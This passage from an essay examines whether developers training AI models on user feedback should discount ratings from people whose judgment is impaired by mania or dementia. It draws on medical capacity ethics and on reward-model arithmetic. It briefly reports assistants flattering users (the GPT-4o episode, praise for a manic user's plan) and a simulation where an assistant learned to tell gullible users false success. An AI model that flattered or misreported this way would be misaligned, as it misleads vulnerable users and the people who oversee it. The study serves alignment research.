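Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has twice given away her savings while manic. When she is well, she signs a document asking a hospital to admit and treat her if she stops sleeping and starts moving money, even if she objects. This is a self-binding directive, also known as a Ulysses contract after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens.

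Feinberg's account could support following her directive, because she made it voluntarily when she was well and her refusal when manic may not be voluntary. He also thought people can bind themselves in advance. But Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would give up all his future freedom. The woman's directive seems acceptable by that standard if it restricts her for a few weeks and she can cancel it once she is well.

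The Committee also supports advance planning. It holds that people should state in a directive when it takes effect and ends, rather than leave this to a capacity assessment, so the woman could name sleeplessness and bank transfers as the trigger. But it insists that others respect a person's decisions at all times. Scholten and Gather conclude that her refusal on the day would override the directive, which would then be useful mainly if she were unconscious. This looks like the weakest point in the Committee's position, because staff would be ignoring a plan she made for exactly this situation.

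On Feinberg's account, if she left no directive, expecting her to be grateful later is not enough to justify setting aside her judgment. Young smokers may know that older smokers tend to regret starting, but stopping them would still be hard paternalism if their choice is voluntary enough now. Later approval could help confirm that an illness caused an earlier refusal, but it can't make a voluntary choice nonvoluntary.

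### When the earlier self will not return

Dementia is harder because the person who wrote the directive will not recover to confirm it. *Advance Directives* discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order. She appeared happy. Suppose she had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and she now has pneumonia.

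Ronald Dworkin, a different philosopher from Gerald, thought doctors should follow such a directive. According to Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he separated people's interest in having pleasant experiences from their "critical interests", which are interests in having what they value become reality. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in having it preserved, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's earlier wish to avoid what she saw as an undignified end would likewise still be hers, even if she no longer understood it. Dworkin also thought her earlier self had authority over her present one because only the earlier self was autonomous.

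Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputed Ronald Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She noticed that his idea of autonomy combines the ability to value something with the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can damage the ability to act on a value while leaving the ability to hold it. A woman who once prized independence above everything may stop caring about it but still care deeply about her family, even though she is too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks that her present values should then decide how others treat her, and that someone else can arrange the visit.

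This is persuasive for a person who still has real commitments. Its implications are less clear for Margo, who may simply enjoy painting. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin would protect even a mere preference, because she thinks control over one's own experiences is a large part of why autonomy matters. Rebecca Dresser argued that a decision made today can affect only the present and future, so there is little point in serving interests the patient no longer has.

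Jeff McMahan thought that a person's earlier and later selves have less reason to care about each other as the psychological connection between them weakens. He still favoured the earlier self in a case like Margo's, partly because he doubted that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in continuing to live. Jaworska replied that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the patient's survival is entirely at stake.

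Jaworska's argument does not carry over easily to mania. The values that survive in dementia are usually ones the person already held, but mania can bring new enthusiasms. If the ability to value were enough to give present wishes authority, the manic woman's wish to give away her savings would override her own directive. Lacking this ability can also count against a patient. *The ability to value* proposes adding it to the tests of capacity, so that a severely depressed person who understands everything but can no longer care about the future might fail.

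### Wishes without authority

Nearly all sides agree that a person's wishes still count after they lose the final say. One reason, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on capacity, is that how well someone's life goes depends partly on whether they get what they care about. There are also practical reasons. A treatment may fail if the patient resists it, and someone with a long-term illness will need to trust doctors again.

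In English law, the Mental Capacity Act requires anyone making a best-interests decision to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, according to *From best interests to better interests*. Scholten and Gather, who defend capacity tests, also want substitute decision-makers to give weight to the person's choices even when those choices have no legal force.

It takes judgment to decide what a person's wish means as well as how much weight to give it. Scholten and Gather warn that people with severe brain disorders sometimes make automatic movements that express nothing, but that carers can also dismiss meaningful behaviour as a symptom. A man with dementia who shakes his head at a pill might object to the medicine, its taste or the way the nurse spoke to him. He may be unable to make a valid refusal, but the nurse still has to find out which, because the remedy could be a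 different medicine, some jam to mask the taste or an apology.

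## Does a test made for medical consent apply to a rating?

A nurse can ask a patient who shakes his head at a pill what he meant, but a developer usually can't ask a user about a thumbs-down. The developer also isn't seeking consent to treat the user. Whether a capacity test makes sense for a rating depends on how the developer plans to use the rating.

### What the rating is for

Coyne describes three roles for annotators' judgments. Although the account is about paid annotators, each role could in principle be given to users.

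Annotators may serve to extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to look at. They should then answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. If user feedback worked this way, a developer could discount any rating it disagreed with, whether or not the user was manic. But users aren't told what the designers want, and a company that only wanted its own views repeated would have little reason to collect ratings from millions of strangers.

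Ratings may instead serve as evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. To judge whether a dose of medicine is correct, the developer should give less weight to raters who are less likely to know. But ratings used to estimate how many users find a joke offensive work like a poll. Users who are manic or have dementia belong in that poll because they are users too, and leaving them out would make the estimate less accurate.

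Finally, raters may have authority as representatives of the public, in which case discounting someone's rating would come close to taking away their vote. Coyne thinks it is inconsistent to treat raters both as representatives of the public and as an extension of the designers' judgment. A developer that removes people who disagree with it can't claim to follow the public.

Developers seem to treat users' ratings as evidence. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong" and that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

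### How a rating differs from consent

Suppose the sleepless user with the business plan is a man in a manic episode. At two in the morning, he tells the assistant that he is going to quit his job and invest all his savings. It praises the plan, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. He then asks for code for the company's website. The code crashes, and he gives it a thumbs-down. When he mentions that he hasn't slept, the assistant urges him to go to bed before he resigns, and he gives that a thumbs-down too.

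A doctor might well find that this man can't make decisions about his own treatment. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) cites a study that found impaired capacity for treatment decisions in 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania. They often regain capacity in about a month. People ill enough for admission are probably more impaired than most manic people using a chatbot at home, but even a firm finding of incapacity would answer a different question from the developer's.

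A patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, while the man's ratings mostly affect replies to other people. Some feedback shouldn't affect other people at all. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected criticisms and corrections users typed during real conversations. They used a model to judge which ones should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan, the correction is useful for that user but shouldn't change the recipe other people get.

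Doctors need a yes-or-no verdict on a patient's capacity before an operation, but a developer can count a thumbs-up fully, partly or not at all. A borderline case therefore doesn't have to face the all-or-nothing "cliff-edge" that Auckland describes in the law.

When a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides for them. But if the developer drops the man's rating, nobody supplies the rating he would have given when well. Other users' ratings then count for more, and most of those users have never been manic.

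Doctors are also supposed to talk to patients first and assess them at their best. The man is rating replies in the middle of the night after days without sleep, and nobody will ask him to rate them again in the morning.

Consent is valid only if the patient knows what they are agreeing to, and raters often don't know what they are agreeing to when they send a rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, 13 eBay customers who tried a feedback tool disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the content they had just received or to the whole feature. Several could imagine wanting to take back something they had sent "in the heat of the moment". Some existing products send the vote as soon as the user taps, before explaining how the company will use it. If developers required the understanding that doctors require for consent, they would have to discard ratings from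 many healthy people.

Testimony is a closer legal comparison. US federal courts set no mental qualification for witnesses. The official commentary in Justia's *Rule 601* describes a witness wholly without capacity as "difficult to imagine" and treats mental capacity as a matter of "weight and credibility" for the jury. UNC School of Government's *Competency of Witnesses [Rule 601]* cites a North Carolina case in which witnesses could testify even though they abused alcohol and hallucinogens and had been impaired on the night in question. By analogy, the man's ratings should be considered. But the developer has only a tapped rating and some text to judge by, whereas a jury can watch lawyers question a witness.

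### The four abilities in a rating

The four-abilities model can still help to identify what might be wrong with a rating. The table gives one way to translate it.

| Ability | Consenting to treatment | Rating a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | Settling on an option and communicating it | Tapping the intended thumb, for the intended reply |
| Understanding | Grasping the illness, the treatment and the alternatives | Following the reply and remembering the request |
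| Appreciation | Believing that the facts apply to oneself | Believing that the reply's advice or warnings apply to oneself |
| Reasoning | Using the facts to compare options by what one cares about | Comparing the reply with what one needed from it |

The man's most likely problem is with appreciation. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* quotes Grisso and Appelbaum's definition, under which a person lacks appreciation if cognitive deficits or an emotional state stop them accepting that their disorder is relevant to their own circumstances. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* reports that appreciation is the ability more often impaired in psychiatric patients, while other patients mainly struggle with reasoning. Gergel and Owen link incapacity in mania to a loss of appreciation and of insight into being ill, and warn that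 a manic person's cognitive skills may still be good. They describe a patient, P, who recalled believing during mania that "everybody else is making a wrong diagnosis". The man could follow every sentence about sleep and explain clearly why he disliked the reply without seeing that it was about him.

However, passing the test would not make a rating reliable. Assessors deliberately ignore whether a patient's choice is correct, but a developer using ratings as evidence needs to know whether the ratings are correct. A Christian Scientist may have full capacity to refuse an operation, yet her thumbs-down would be poor evidence that a surgeon's explanation was inaccurate. The simulated users who rewarded false booking reports in Williams and colleagues' experiment had unimpaired judgment but couldn't see that the booking had failed. Someone who can't weigh up an operation may still be able to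 tell whether a soup tastes good. The four abilities are therefore more useful to a developer as a list of possible faults than as a pass-or-fail test.

### Whose stakes?

The stakes of a rating are its effect on later users. If the man's thumbs-up misleads training, the assistant may praise the next person who writes in the middle of the night wanting to resign. If his thumbs-down on the code is mistaken, the assistant may learn to avoid code that worked. One rating among a million changes almost nothing, so the stakes depend on how the developer handles all ratings of the same kind.

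Developers can harm later users in a manic episode by wrongly counting thumbs-downs on advice about sleep or by wrongly ignoring them. The first mistake may lead the assistant to give those users less of this advice, and the second may mean it keeps giving them a lecture that makes them close the app.

When the stakes are high, the developer has a reason to look for more evidence before relying on a user's rating, but the stakes don't make the user a worse judge. Lowering the rating's weight because the subject is dangerous would therefore be a mistake. A manic user who reports that the assistant got his medication dose wrong may be right, and his report is among the most important the developer will receive.

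### Why one weight for the man is wrong

His thumbs-up for the praise is the least reliable of the three ratings. Mania often removes doubt and leads to extreme spending, so his approval is weak evidence that the reply served his interests. It is good evidence that he enjoyed the praise, but the developer could have guessed that without the rating. His opinion of the reply after the episode ends would be a fairer test.

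The thumbs-down on the code is much more reliable, because the code would crash for anyone. It could still be wrong. *Cognitive Processes and Legal Capacity in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* found weaker attention and working memory during mood episodes, so he may have pasted in only half the code. But the developer can run the code to check.

The thumbs-down on the advice to sleep is harder to interpret. The advice was sound, since Gergel and Owen list lost sleep among the triggers of manic episodes. If he rejected it because he is sure he is well, his rating is misleading. But perhaps the assistant ignored his question or talked down to him, and he may judge that as well as anyone. A developer who threw the rating away could lose a clue about how to get a manic person to listen to this advice.

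A patient can have capacity for one decision but not for another. *Unwell in hospital but not incapable* (Spencer, Gergel and colleagues, 2018) examined two decisions faced by psychiatric patients with schizophrenia and related psychoses: whether to accept admission and treatment, and whether to give samples and medical data to a research project. About 51% had capacity for the research decision, but only 31% for the treatment decision. Among those assessed for both, 23% had capacity for the research decision but not the treatment decision.

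Three patients showed the reverse pattern and could decide about treatment but not about the research. For two of them, the main obstacle was disorganised thinking, which kept them from understanding the new information about the project, whereas they already knew enough about their treatment to decide about it. The man might similarly judge code well if he has been programming for years and badly if he started last week.

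*Cross-sectional study on the dissociation of decision-making capacity for antipsychotic treatment* (Raffard, Bayard and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result in 27 people with schizophrenia. A third of those who could not consent to antipsychotic drugs could still consent to a COVID-19 vaccination.

These findings may apply only partly to mania. Spencer and colleagues excluded people with bipolar disorder, and in their sample manic symptoms were about equally associated with incapacity for each decision. Mania may therefore affect judgment more evenly than schizophrenia does. But noticing that a program has crashed takes much less judgment than either decision.

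Giving all of a user's ratings the same weight can mislead training, as an invented example shows. Suppose manic users' ratings of code are right 90% of the time, but their ratings of replies about major life plans match their own later opinion only 30% of the time. If they rate both equally often, 60% of their ratings are right overall. A weight based on that average would discount their code ratings too heavily. It would also treat their approval of replies that encourage ruinous plans as weak evidence that those replies are good, when ratings that are wrong 70% of the time are evidence of the opposite.

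### The argument for discounting

The case for discounting has four premises:

1. Users' ratings are evidence about which replies are good.
2. Impaired judgment makes some of these ratings less reliable.
3. Developers should weight evidence by its reliability.
4. They can do so without committing greater wrongs than they prevent.

If all four are true, developers should discount some of the ratings that people give with impaired judgment.

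A rating can be misleading evidence even if the user only means to express a feeling. The man may mean only that the praise delighted him, not that it was good for him, and he can hardly be mistaken about his delight. But the developer takes his thumbs-up as a sign that other people should get similar replies. OpenAI's test users were evidently pleased with the GPT-4o update, but the company had to withdraw it.

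Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that feedback contains information that models miss. They asked two models to improve flawed replies from real conversations, with and without the user's criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with the criticism and 26% without it. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. A written criticism also contains much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

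Many people with bipolar disorder would accept that illness makes their judgment less reliable. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the views of 565 people with the diagnosis on directives like the one the woman with bipolar disorder signed about her savings. 82% were in favour, and 89% of those supporters cited distorted thinking when unwell. One wrote, "I wouldn't have the capacity to make careful, reasoned judgements when unwell." But 26 of the 65 opponents defended their thinking when unwell as valid. Only about 6% of the people on the charity mailing list that received the survey completed it, and the question was about treatment, not chatbots.

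A more awkward objection is that healthy people's ratings are unreliable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where the same annotator had rated the same or similar material more than once. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When two prompts differed only in wording, 16.7% of annotators' harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that users sometimes picked answers with more errors, though they requested truthfulness more than any other value. On this evidence, singling out people who are ill looks arbitrary.

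But other people's mistakes are a reason to hold everyone's ratings to the same standard, not to trust the man's approval of his own plan. That standard would mean discounting some ratings from people who are well. Defenders of discounting can accept this, though it makes illness only one source of error among many, and perhaps a minor one. Checking for consistency wouldn't catch the man's error, since he would probably praise his plan every time.

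Weighting feedback by reliability can also discount people who know something that others don't. Coyne mentions a view from standpoint epistemology (a branch of the theory of knowledge) that often only people in a situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. People who have been manic know what it is like to be told to go to bed when they feel better than they ever have. If developers discount them as a group, the assistant will learn how to talk to manic people mainly from people who have never been manic.

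The best reply is to weight individual ratings rather than people. The man's ratings could then count fully on whether the code ran and whether the assistant was condescending, and count less only on whether his plan was sound. Coyne recommends collecting and processing judgments about different qualities, such as accuracy and style, separately, which would help. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone doesn't show which quality the user had in mind, so developers would need to ask or guess.

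The weights developers choose can change the result a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because these annotators had tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model. But giving everyone equal weight also determines those verdicts, so developers who leave the data alone are still making a choice.

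It is still unclear whether developers can discount ratings without committing greater wrongs. To discount the man's thumbs-up and keep his complaint about the code, a developer would have to infer from one conversation that his approval was unreliable. The developer probably wouldn't tell him, and would sometimes make the same inference about people who were merely excited about a good idea. Judging him this way would also serve no purpose unless the lower weight changed how the assistant treats the next person who is manic.

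## What would discounting do inside the training process?

Discounting the manic user's thumbs-up is meant to change what the assistant tells the next manic user. Whether it does depends on how the developer applies the discount and on who else has rated similar replies. The developer could scale down the rating's effect on training, lower the rationality parameter β for it, or estimate each rater's reliability from their agreement with other raters.

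### Multiplying the loss by a weight

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the scores predict people's choices. For one comparison, the loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the reply the person picked. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. Training reduces the total loss over all comparisons, so the scores end up as a compromise among the raters.

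To discount a choice, the developer multiplies its loss by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. At w = 0.1, ten discounted choices count as much as one ordinary choice, and at w = 0, a discounted choice has no effect on training.

Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons between a reply that validates a risky plan and one that urges caution. Unimpaired users made 20 of them and preferred the validating reply 30% of the time (6 comparisons). Users with impaired judgment made the other 80 and preferred it 90% of the time (72 comparisons). These invented proportions would be wildly unrealistic across all of an assistant's users, but they might occur in a narrow category, such as 3 a.m. conversations about quitting a job.

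Without any discount, validation wins with 78% of the choices. If the impaired users' choices have weight w, its share is:

(6 + 72w) / (20 + 80w)

At w = 0.1, validation has a weighted total of 13.2 out of 28, or 47%, and the cautious reply wins. The two replies tie at w = 0.125, with a weighted total of 15 each. At w = 0.2, validation has 57%, so a developer who discounted these users' feedback by four-fifths would still train the assistant to validate the plan.

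The right weight therefore depends on how many impaired users there are, how strongly they prefer validating replies, and how unreliable they are. If impaired users had made only 20 of the 100 comparisons, the cautious reply would have won without any discount.

### Lowering β instead

The developer could instead leave every choice at full weight and use a lower β for the impaired users. This can have the opposite effect to giving their choices less weight, even though the two methods look equivalent.

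In the choice formula, the share of people who pick a reply determines the product of β and the gap between the two scores. If 80% pick reply A, that product is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the gap is 1.39 when β = 1 and 2.77 when β = 0.5. The gap is wider at the lower β because if people who often slip up still choose A 80% of the time, A must be much better than B. Lowering w instead leaves the gap at 1.39 if these are the only choices the model has to fit, as long as w stays above zero. It only changes how much these choices count relative to other people's.

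When impaired and unimpaired users rate the same replies, the two methods give similar results. In the example, validation and caution tie when β is 0.125 for the impaired users, exactly as they do when w is 0.125. This is because β also multiplies each choice's effect on the scores. At β = 0.1, the cautious reply leads by 0.15 points, compared with 0.11 at w = 0.1.

If only the impaired users rate such replies, the methods give very different results. Their 90% preference implies a lead of 2.2 for validation at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.1. A developer who lowered β out of distrust for these users would therefore get a reward model that favoured validation ten times as strongly. If training added this score to separate scores for safety and helpfulness, those scores would be less likely to outweigh it.

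β accounts only for random errors, which would leave people choosing each reply about half the time. Under the formula, a 90% preference therefore implies a huge difference in quality, even if mania caused the preference.

Developers can infer only the product of β and the gap from the choices, so they can't read β off them either. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) both fix the scale of the scores, which lets developers compare one rater's β with another's. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β itself requires a set of scores that the developer already knows by other means.

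### When nobody else writes such prompts

The 47% result depends on the reward model giving the two replies the same scores whoever is asking. A real reward model takes the conversation as input, and someone who hasn't slept for three nights may write about a plan quite differently from someone who has. A flexible model can learn to score the replies separately for each kind of message.

Suppose only impaired users write the sleepless kind of prompt. Validation's weighted share of the choices on those prompts is 72w out of 80w, which is 90% whether w is 1, 0.1 or 0.001. The discount gives these choices less weight than other users' choices, but those are about other prompts, so the next manic user gets the same validation as before. Training can separate users in this way, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where the assistant encouraged only the gullible 2% of users.

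At w = 0, the reward model learns nothing from impaired users' choices, so it has to score replies to their prompts based on other users' choices on similar prompts. If it treats their prompts like unimpaired users' messages about risky plans, it will favor cautious replies. But an excited message about a new company also resembles a message from someone celebrating a promotion, and people who share good news tend to like warm replies, so the model may favor those instead. The developer would have to test the model to find out which kind of reply it favors.

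Regularization changes these results. Regularization methods keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, often by penalizing large numbers inside the model. In a simple example, the developer adds five times the square of the score gap to the loss. The table shows how often the reward model would expect users to choose validation, with and without this penalty.

| Weight on impaired users' choices | Same scores for everyone | Separate scores for impaired users' prompts | Separate scores with a penalty |
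|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 90% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 90% | 69% |
| 0.125 | 50% | 90% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 90% | 57% |
| 0 | 30% | No data | 50% |

With the penalty, a lower weight does weaken the preference for validation, because the penalty counteracts the discounted choices. But it does so by shrinking the gap towards zero, so it can at most make the model indifferent between the replies. In a real network, the penalty applies to thousands or billions of internal numbers that also handle other users' prompts. It would tend to move the scores towards whatever training on those prompts favours, which might or might not be caution. The penalty also reduces the problem with β. At β = 0.1, validation leads by 0.31 points instead of 22.

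Experiments with real networks suggest that the effect of a weight is hard to predict. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and made mistakes on one animal count up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the number of pictures labelled as dogs. Byrd and Lipton found a similar pattern when they trained a language model to recognise whether two sentences meant the same thing.

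Their explanation is that weights determine which mistakes matter most, so they have no effect once a large network fits every training example. Penalizing large values in the network's parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a theory of why this happens in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reported results consistent with the original experiments.

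Developers may train a reward model for only a few passes over its data, so weights probably matter more there than they did after 1,000 passes. But a weight of 0.1 doesn't guarantee a tenth of the influence, because influence also depends on when training stops and how strong the penalty is. Developers usually choose those settings for other reasons.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Both methods require the developer to decide whom to discount and by how much. A much older method tries to work this out from the ratings themselves. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which addresses errors in patients' medical records, shows how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

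*Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stan, describes the model behind the method. Each item has a true category that nobody sees, and some categories are more common than others. Each rater has their own pattern of errors, meaning a probability of giving each answer for each true category. A rater who always gives the cautious answer would have a different pattern from one who clicks at random.

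The calculation alternates between estimating how accurate each rater is and estimating which reply is better. Suppose the current estimates are that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and that before counting their votes, either reply is equally likely to be better. The 90% rater picks the cautious reply and the other two pick the validating one. The odds in favour of the cautious reply are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3), or 4 to 1, so by this method it has an 80% chance of being better even though it lost the vote.

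The next step re-estimates each rater's accuracy. On this item, the 90% rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the others get 0.2 each. After doing this for every item, the method uses the new accuracy estimates to judge the items again. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this to paid annotators' comparisons. They used the estimates to decide which reply had won, dropped apparent ties, and gave more weight to comparisons that reliable annotators agreed on. The gains were often modest. With one common training method, a small Llama model's win rate against a reference model on hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were much larger with a training method that had been unstable on the original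 data.

The weighting had less effect than one might expect. The formula never gives a comparison a weight below one half, however much the annotators disagree. Without the weighting but with the new verdicts on which reply had won, the Llama model still scored 45.4%.

This would be difficult with user feedback. The method needs several people to judge the same item, but users mostly rate replies in their own conversations, and many rate very few. Even the paid annotators received unstable reliability scores, some extremely low, when they had judged only a handful of comparisons. A developer could group similar conversations and treat them as one item, but the results would then depend heavily on which conversations the developer counted as similar.

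A more serious problem is that agreement measures closeness to the majority. Suppose ten people rate the same long series of replies, and eight of them have impaired judgment, with the same preferences as in the 100 comparisons. The method can estimate that validation is better, and that the impaired raters are right 90% of the time and the unimpaired raters only 30%. It would then discount the two unimpaired raters, whose judgment the developer most wanted to keep.

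The same ratings fit equally well with the reverse conclusion, that caution is better and that the impaired raters are right 10% of the time and the unimpaired raters 70%. Stan's documentation recommends assuming at the start that raters tend to do better than chance, which is sensible for most tasks but here decides the question in the majority's favour.

Methods that learn β along with the scores have this problem too. Shejole and colleagues let a rater's β range from 1 (an ideal annotator) through 0 (someone clicking at random) to −1 (someone who tends to pick the worse reply). In their experiments, the method coped well with random and adversarial raters. But if it had only the 100 comparisons and set β at 1 for the impaired group, it would set the unimpaired group's β at about −0.39, wrongly treating the careful users as somewhat inclined to pick the worse reply.

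Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If they do, ten raters who agree are much stronger evidence than one. But if all ten are manic, their shared illness may be why they agree. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies this problem with AI systems as the raters. In one of its examples, a method that treated three raters as independent gave the wrong answer a probability of nearly 1, even though it used the correct error rates for each rater.

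Estimating reliability from agreement is therefore most useful when unreliable raters are a scattered minority. It could identify a drunk user who clicks at random if sober users had rated the same replies. It is least useful on topics where most raters share a delusion.

### Adjusting β for each choice

The most relevant experiment judges individual choices and makes no attempt to judge people. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model to estimate how likely it was that each choice reflected a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic error in reasoning. They then set β for that choice:

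β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is the estimated probability of bias, θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula almost an on-off switch. A choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.998, while one with a 60% chance gets 0.002, which almost removes it from training.

The main dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, such as anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first information one receives. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The team used simulated raters instead of people, and made them biased by having them choose the wrong answer three times as often as the right one. The team then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a language model.

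On new questions, the resulting model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Models trained with a fixed β fell to about 1.8%, whether β was 1, 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. This fits the arithmetic above, because discounting every choice equally still leaves three-quarters of the choices favoring the wrong answer.

A second test shows this more directly. On a smaller dataset, the team set β by whether the question tends to cause bias, regardless of which answer the rater picked. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% with no adjustment. When β depended only on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%. The test had only 21 questions, but the gap is large and has an obvious cause. When someone avoids a common error, their choice is especially informative, and discounting everyone who faced the question discards that information. Similarly, discounting every choice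 made in conversations that look manic would discard the choices of the few manic users who preferred the reply that told them to wait a week.

The method also depends on how well the judging model recognises each bias. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the final model beat the fixed-β version by more than 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, little better than chance, the gain was a percentage point or less, though the poor judging did no visible harm in these tests.

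These results are good evidence that selective discounting can work, at least when the question has a known right answer. One of the questions that motivated the study was whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The right answer is "bank teller", because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. There is no similar rule for deciding whether to tell a manic user that their plan is brilliant, needs work or can wait until next week.

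The method also used the right answers. The team chose k and θ by checking which values best separated right answers from biased ones. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse judge's scores that pointed the wrong way. To do this for mania, a developer would need choices already labelled as distorted or sound, and someone would have to decide on the labels.

Every question in the main dataset also came with one correct choice, so the reward model could still learn from that choice after the method removed the biased ones. If impaired users never pick the cautious reply and nobody else writes prompts like theirs, removing their bad choices leaves the reward model with no good choices to learn from for those prompts.

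There is less evidence about how real people's reasoning ability affects their ratings. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025) gave participants a test of rational thinking, then had them judge GPT-4's answers to similar questions twice. High scorers gave the same verdict both times in 92% of cases, and low scorers in 45%. But the experiment had only ten participants, the paper doesn't give the size of each group, and one doctoral student wrote all the reference answers. At one point, the paper also describes the groups as legal experts and the general population, which is a different comparison. The study is too weak to support any policy on whose ratings should count. Even a sound version would mainly show that people who do well on reasoning questions are good at marking them.

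### Why behaviour cannot settle what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal which choices are mistakes, however much data a developer collects. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents how much the person values each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, confusion and bias, but an observer sees only the actions.

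Any set of actions is compatible with any reward function if the observer is free to choose the planner, the process that turns values into actions. Suppose the sleepless man picks the validating reply every time. At least three explanations predict the same choices. He may value encouragement and be good at choosing it. He may value his savings, but mania may lead him to choose the opposite of what he values. Or he may value nothing and pick validating replies out of habit.

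Under the choice formula, if validation leads by 2.2 and β is 1, he chooses validation 90% of the time. He also chooses it 90% of the time if caution leads by 2.2 and β is −1. His ratings are evidence for validation if β is positive and against it if β is negative, but the sign can't be inferred from his ratings.

More observations wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific remedy, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, fails too. Some of the simplest explanations are ones nobody would accept, such as that people are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, including their mistakes. And for any sensible account of a person, there is an equally simple one in which they want the opposite and always act against what they want.

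Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further assumption. Observers have to add "normative assumptions", the paper's term for beliefs about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasonably rational behaviour. People do this constantly. When a man gives away his savings in a manic week, his friends usually agree that something has gone wrong, because they share assumptions about what he cares about.

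Every discount for impaired judgment needs an assumption of this kind. Horter and colleagues assumed that people would, on reflection, want the textbook answer to a reasoning problem, and few would dispute that. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that most raters are better than chance. Even setting β to 1 for everybody assumes that people value most what they choose most often.

For the man with the business plan, it is natural to assume, but not certain, that his opinion after the episode is a better guide than his opinion during it. The survey on self-binding directives suggests that many people with bipolar disorder would make the same assumption. If he wishes a month later that the assistant had told him to wait, that regret is one more piece of behaviour with two possible explanations. He may now see the plan clearly, or he may be in the low mood that often follows mania and undervalue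 a good idea.

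## Can impairment be detected from a conversation?

To discount ratings from users with impaired judgment, a developer must first identify those ratings. Doctors have similar difficulty recognizing impaired judgment, even though they meet their patients in person.

### How well doctors do

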